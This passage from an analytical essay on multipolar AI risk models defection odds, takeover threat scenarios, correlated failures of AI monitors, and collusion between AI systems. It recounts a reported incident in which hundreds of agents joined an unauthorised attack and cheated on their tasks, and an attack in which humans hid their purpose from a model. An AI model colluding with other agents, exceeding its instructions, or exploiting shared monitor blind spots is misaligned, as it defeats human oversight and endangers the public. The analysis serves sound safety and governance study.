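The advantage depends on the votes being independent. If all five governments rely on the same AI for advice, a secret loyalty in that AI could influence every vote. If the chips are all in one country, its army could seize them and ignore the other governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would make a seizure less rewarding. Each country would also need engineers who could shut down its own share.

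Spreading the project across more sites makes theft more likely. If five sites hold the weights and each has an independent 5 percent chance of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 23 percent. The partners could reduce this risk by keeping the weights in one place and dividing the keys needed to run them, just as some nuclear weapons require two people to launch. They would then depend more on the host country not to bypass the keys.

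A joint project is hardest to negotiate when one country is far ahead. A government that thinks it has an even chance of winning may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble that could leave it powerless. If it thinks its chance is 95 percent, it has much less reason to accept an equal share. It might still agree if it feared a preventive war, needed its partners' chipmaking machines, or worried about which of its own citizens would control a national project.

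## What defection looks like among several powers

If governments reject a joint project and none of them dominates, several groups will each run their own advanced AI. Any of these groups could break the rules the others keep, or try to seize power, and the rest would have to stop it themselves. More groups mean more chances for one to defect, so the safety of this world depends mainly on how much a single defector can achieve.

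### How often somebody defects

Suppose each group has an independent 1 percent chance of defecting in any given year. With 5 groups, the chance of at least one defection in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. With 50 groups, it is 39 percent. Adding years has the same effect as adding groups, so over ten years the chance is 39 percent with 5 groups and 99.3 percent with 50. With dozens of such groups, a defection is likely within a decade, so the world has to be able to survive one.

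The most reckless group can matter more than the average. If 49 groups each have a 0.1 percent chance of defecting and one has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one defects is about 14 percent, and most of that comes from the one group. Even if the other 49 became perfectly safe, the risk would only fall to 10 percent.

The number of groups depends on what it takes to run a dangerous system. Only a few governments and companies can train a leading model today, but far more groups can use one. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its models lists 37 labels for groups. This is only a rough sign that dozens of groups are already willing to misuse commercial AI, since many of them may be minor criminals.

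The calculation also assumes that the groups decide independently. If all 50 ran copies of one AI system and defections came only from a flaw in that system, the chance of any defection in a year would fall from 39 percent to 1 percent. But if a defection did occur, all 50 copies would defect at once, and nobody would be left to resist them. More varied systems would make defections more frequent but smaller.

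### How far one defector can get

The ratio form of the contest success function gives a rough estimate of a defector's chance of winning. Its decisiveness parameter sets how strongly an edge in strength raises that chance. In an invented example, a defector has 10 percent of the world's total strength, and everyone else unites against it. The defector's AI may also make each unit of its strength several times as effective as a unit of its opponents' strength.

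| Defector's edge in quality | Chance of winning, decisiveness 1 | Chance of winning, decisiveness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 3-fold | 25% | 4% |
| 6-fold | 40% | 23% |
| 9-fold | 50% | 50% |
| 12-fold | 57% | 70% |

High decisiveness protects the united majority until the defector has a ninefold advantage, which exactly offsets its smaller numbers. Beyond that point, high decisiveness helps the defector.

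A group that starts out level with the others could get such an edge by improving its AI in secret. Suppose its AI doubles in quality every month while everyone else's doubles every two months. Its edge passes ninefold after a little over six months. If the others notice and respond after three months, the edge is 2.8-fold and the defector has a 3 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 3. If they respond after seven months, the chance is 67 percent. Good intelligence about rivals could therefore protect the majority better than a modest increase in the majority's own strength.

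The same formula shows whether dividing power among more groups is safer. The next table gives the yearly chance that some group defects and wins when decisiveness is 3, the groups are equally strong, each has a 1 percent chance of defecting in a year, and the rest always unite against a defector.

| Defector's edge in quality | 5 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0.0004% |
| 12-fold | 4.7% | 0.7% |
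| 100-fold | 4.9% | 36% |

Dividing power among more groups is safer when AI amplifies a defector's strength only moderately, because each defector starts with so little. When the amplification is extreme, even a group with 2 percent of the world's strength can win, and a world of 50 groups has many more potential winners than a world of 5. In this example, the two worlds are equally dangerous when the defector has about a 24-fold edge. At a decisiveness of 1 and with no edge in quality, the number of groups makes no difference, because 50 groups produce about ten times as many defections as 5, but each is a tenth as likely to succeed.

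These figures apply to conquest. A defector that only wants to cause destruction doesn't have to defeat anyone's army, so its small share of total strength protects the others much less. The danger from such attacks depends mostly on how many groups there are and how well everyone has prepared.

### The case for several powers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose model compares attack, defence and lag times, think humans would probably be safer with several AI powers than with one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of being *aligned*, or having values that match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. With 20 independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88 percent.

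But an ally may not be strong enough to help. If all the unaligned systems united against the aligned tenth, it would be in the same position as the defector in the first table. It would win 10 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, which is no better than having a single AGI, and only 0.1 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 3. The argument therefore works only if the unaligned systems are divided. They may well be, because systems with different goals have no obvious reason to fight on the same side. If two hostile blocs each had 45 percent of total strength, both would want the aligned systems as allies, and those systems could ask for protection for humans in return. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence through coalitions.

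The case for several powers is much stronger if most systems are aligned. If 90 percent are, a single winner chosen at random would be unaligned 10 percent of the time. With several powers, the aligned majority could unite against the rest, and at a decisiveness of 3 it would lose only 0.1 percent of the time.

A reader of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft thought it unlikely that exactly one AGI in ten would be friendly. Developers who use similar methods may all succeed or all fail. A 10 percent success rate could then mean a 10 percent chance that every system is aligned and a 90 percent chance that none is. In that case, having more systems wouldn't help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that several powers might fight long wars in which humans would be the civilian casualties, so their preference for a multipolar outcome depends on such wars being rare.

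A participant in the forum discussion *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* expected wars to be rare because AGIs would know almost everything about each other's strength, so the weaker side would give way without a fight. The participant thought no AGI could dominate as long as none had more than half of all power, and preferred a limit of 20 percent. Three AGIs at that limit could still form a bloc with 60 percent. Another participant thought a world with 100 such powers would be too unstable to last more than a few years.

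Rivals can also combine before a leader gets too far ahead. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a larger empire grows faster, so a player who gets ahead of the computer's empires usually wins. Human opponents often see this coming and prevent it by allying against the leader. But players can talk instantly and mostly care only about winning, whereas governments take months to negotiate and have other aims. If AI doubled a leader's strength every few weeks, an alliance might form too late.

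Several powers would also give developers more chances to learn. If one of twenty AI systems turns out to be misaligned, the others may be able to contain it, and developers can study what went wrong before they build the next one. Developers learned much of how to make today's language models behave through trial and error on earlier models, but trial and error only helps if the first serious failure is small enough to survive.

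### The case that one attacker is enough

Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, fears a world of several powers even if technical alignment is solved. He expects developers to build AGI that follows orders, because this seems easier than giving it good values and because the people in charge like having power. The first group to succeed could try to stop everyone else from building AGI, but it may hesitate because trying might fail or start a nuclear war. More and more groups would then get AGI.

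Herd argues that somebody will eventually order an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, improve its own intelligence and then attack. He thinks whoever does this first will probably win. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but a group that waits may be destroyed before it can punish the attacker.

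If the first attacker usually wins, adding groups can make each of them more likely to attack. Suppose a group values another year of peace at 60, victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and thinks its own attack would have a 50 percent chance of success. Attacking is then worth 50. Suppose also that each of the other groups has a 1 percent chance of attacking this year, and that any attack on this group would succeed. Waiting is then worth 55 if there are 10 groups in total, but only 37 if there are 50, so the group would keep the peace in the first case and attack in the second. In the earlier count, each group's chance of defecting stayed at 1 percent, but here it would rise with the number of groups.

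Herd thinks the world might survive, though not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligences. He notes that the nuclear standoff has lasted so far with only nine participants. He hopes the first governments to have AGI will declare a moratorium on further development, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely so that others accept it. In a later comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, he concluded that the only strategy likely to last is to prevent AGI from spreading or to have a benevolent group take over. Both proposals rely on enforcement by one power or a small coalition, and somebody could capture the enforcer.

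Herd's argument depends heavily on the first attacker winning. Defenders can also build self-copying factories, and if both sides' forces grow at the same rate, the attacker gains no edge. A ruthless group could gain one by turning everything it has into weapons while the others keep to their budgets and treaties, but it would have to stay hidden while its factories grew. Herd suggests that it could build them underground or far from Earth, but that would probably take longer and give the others more time to find them.

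Herd also summarises Steve Byrnes's argument, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, that a misaligned AGI could attack sooner, before society has strengthened its defences. It would attack without restraint, chiefly by triggering a full nuclear war. One attacker could then do more harm than many defenders could prevent, even if it could not conquer them in an ordinary war. Herd thinks this is less likely than his own scenario, because he expects the first AGIs mostly to obey their owners and those owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks. But Byrnes's scenario doesn't require a large lead, because the attacker would use weapons that others had already built.

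### Many weak points and one attacker

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether AI systems that follow human intentions could protect society against one trying to take over. It describes a defence with several imperfect layers, such as network security, early warning of epidemics and protection for power stations. If an attack had to pass three independent layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks, only one in a thousand would succeed.

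But an attacker may be able to choose a route that avoids most of the layers. Under what the post calls the "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. If there are six such domains and the defenders have a 90 percent chance of holding each, the chance that they lose at least one is 47 percent. The theorem is true almost by definition, so the disagreement is about whether winning any single domain is enough for a takeover.

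The law can make the defenders' task harder. An AI that works for a company or government has to stay within its owner's legal powers, while an attacking AI can steal money and break into other people's computers. A private firm's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' systems, and a police AI can act only after somebody breaks a law and only on its own country's territory. If a foreign company's AI gained power by legal means, such as persuasion, no police force could stop it, and if an army stopped it, the company's home country might treat this as an act of war.

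Defenders also benefit from acting legally. They can openly get money, staff and help from the authorities, and people have more reason to trust them. The post concludes that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, so several powers might face a threat to everyone's survival even if alignment were technically solved. Governments could help defenders by agreeing in advance on when they may act against a dangerous AI in another country. Otherwise, they might argue about jurisdiction while the attacker grew stronger.

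### When a defector rents its AI

A defector that uses somebody else's AI is easier to stop than one that owns its system. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used the company's model Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers hid what they were doing from the model. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

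Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work they would otherwise have done, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. But the attackers succeeded against only a small number of targets, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The large increase in activity therefore didn't produce a comparable increase in power.

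Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, warned the organisations affected where appropriate, and worked with the authorities. A company in one country thus interrupted an operation it attributed to another country's government. These details come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, and other companies may have missed similar campaigns.

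This check works only while the defector has to use a system that someone else monitors. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by several months, so a provider controls access to a given level of hacking ability for no longer than that. Defenders could still use that time to fix the weaknesses the new model can find.

### AI systems that fail together

Several powers can check each other's AI systems only if the systems don't share weaknesses. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.8, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, 8.2 percent get past both, so the second monitor adds very little.

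Monitors built by different companies may not be independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. It concludes that counting providers can overstate how varied a group of models is, and warns that similar AI agents may be ineffective at overseeing each other.

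*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that this is because the models share training data from the public internet, are trained to be helpful with similar human feedback, and have similar basic designs. But part of the correlation is automatic, because the models' forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. Three models that answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

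*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader objection of this kind. Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would otherwise expect. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58 percent of questions. But if half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95 percent of those and 45 percent of the hard ones right, the figure rises to about 70 percent, even if their mistakes are unrelated within each group. The extra agreement would look like a shared flaw, although it arises only because the same questions are hard for both models.

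This objection matters less for safety than for measuring how similar the models are. In the example, the chance that both models are wrong rises from 9 percent to 15 percent. A monitor that fails on the hard cases gives little protection, whatever the reason it fails, and a defector would look for those cases.

Different models are usually thought to make the same errors because they share components, such as training data or an underlying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a labour market in which firms screen applicants with either the same model or different ones. If every firm uses the same model, an applicant whom it misjudges may be rejected everywhere. An attack that one government's AI overlooks could likewise get past every government's AI.

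A country that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation, may copy that model's blind spots along with its abilities. Distillation could keep several powers close in capability, which makes it harder for one to conquer the others, but it could also make their models more likely to fail at the same time.

Developers could deliberately build systems that fail in different ways. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that many tasks allow equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases, but that standard training often doesn't produce this variety. It also cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who show that each decision-maker may do best by using a shared system even when everyone would be better off with more varied ones. A government that chooses the most accurate monitor could therefore weaken the whole group's defences.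 Agreeing to use different monitors would help, but governments would have to test whether the systems fail on different cases, not just check who made them.

### Collusion between systems

AI systems that notice a defection might join it. The strongest evidence so far comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of a single research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the unauthorised message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

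The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. They joined partly because they wanted to help their "peers" cheat on the test, and some took risks that could make them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but this made little difference because hundreds of others continued.

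The incident is weak evidence about whether rival governments' AI systems would collude. All the agents belonged to one company, many had impossible tasks that encouraged them to cheat, and their training had sometimes rewarded cooperation with other agents. But the incident is much better evidence against relying on copies of a model to police each other.

The investigation itself illustrates the difficulty. The records were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of them, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. They didn't notice any specific case of lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Another developer's model might have been a better choice, if its mistakes were different enough from Sol's.

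*AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humans if they coordinated, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. If ten governments each rely on AI for their armies and factories, and those AI systems act together, dividing power among the governments gives people almost no protection.

Differences among the AI systems would make such a plot harder to keep secret. If 20 different systems all had to take part and each had an independent 10 percent chance of informing its owner, the plot would stay secret only 12 percent of the time. If they were copies that all made the same decision, it would stay secret 90 percent of the time. Governments could reward systems that report a plot and limit private communication between systems. Dictators use similar methods to prevent coups, though some coups still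 succeed.

### Defenders who don't unite

The tables assumed that everyone else joins forces against a defector. If they don't, even a modest edge can be dangerous. Suppose there are ten equally strong powers and one defects with a twofold edge in quality. At a decisiveness of 3, it has a 1 percent chance of beating the other nine together. If it can fight them one at a time without losing strength, it has an 89 percent chance of winning each war and a 35 percent chance of winning all nine. Its chances improve if it can use the factories and weapons it captures, and worsen if each war weakens it.

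Each defender may also prefer to let the others fight. Suppose the defector has a sixfold edge. It wins 23 percent of the time against all nine defenders and 30 percent if one stays out. A defender that would lose 100 if the defector won therefore gains about 7 by joining. If fighting uses up resources worth 10, the defender does better by staying out, even though its help would be worth about 61 to the nine defenders in total. If three stay out for this reason, the defector's chance of winning rises to 50 percent.

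An alliance can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to punish members that don't help, or to pay more of the most exposed members' expenses. The defector can respond by promising to leave some members alone. Even a government that doubted the promise might accept it if the alternative were to fight immediately.

Members may also disagree about whether a defection has happened. A secret training run can look like ordinary commercial research, and a government that accuses a rival may have other reasons to want that rival weakened. If the defector's AI is doubling in quality every month, it improves up to eightfold while members spend three months arguing about the evidence.

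### Competition that rewards cutting safeguards

Mutual checking could also weaken gradually without anyone breaking an agreement. Suppose two powers start equal. The first reinvests everything it can and grows by 50 percent a year. The second spends part of its income on testing its AI and protecting its citizens, and grows by 40 percent. The first is twice as strong as the second after ten years and nine times as strong after 32. The second may cut its safeguards to keep up, even if both powers would prefer to have safeguards.

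AI systems that copy themselves could face the same pressure. Those that use all their resources for copying would come to outnumber those that use some to help people. The systems might also change one another's values as they learn from each other. Even if every system were aligned at first, later ones might not be.

Carelessness can also harm the power that cuts safeguards. If the faster-growing power has a 5 percent chance each year of losing control of its AI, it has only about a 19 percent chance of keeping control for 32 years. But the careful power would benefit only if it survived its rival's failure. A shared minimum standard would remove the advantage of cutting safeguards, provided inspectors could detect cheating before the cheater got too far ahead.

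Strong defences would make this easier for the careful power, because it wouldn't have to match its rival's growth to stay safe. But they would also protect the rival. A power that could resist any attack could refuse inspection, and the others would have no way to stop it from building an AI it couldn't control.
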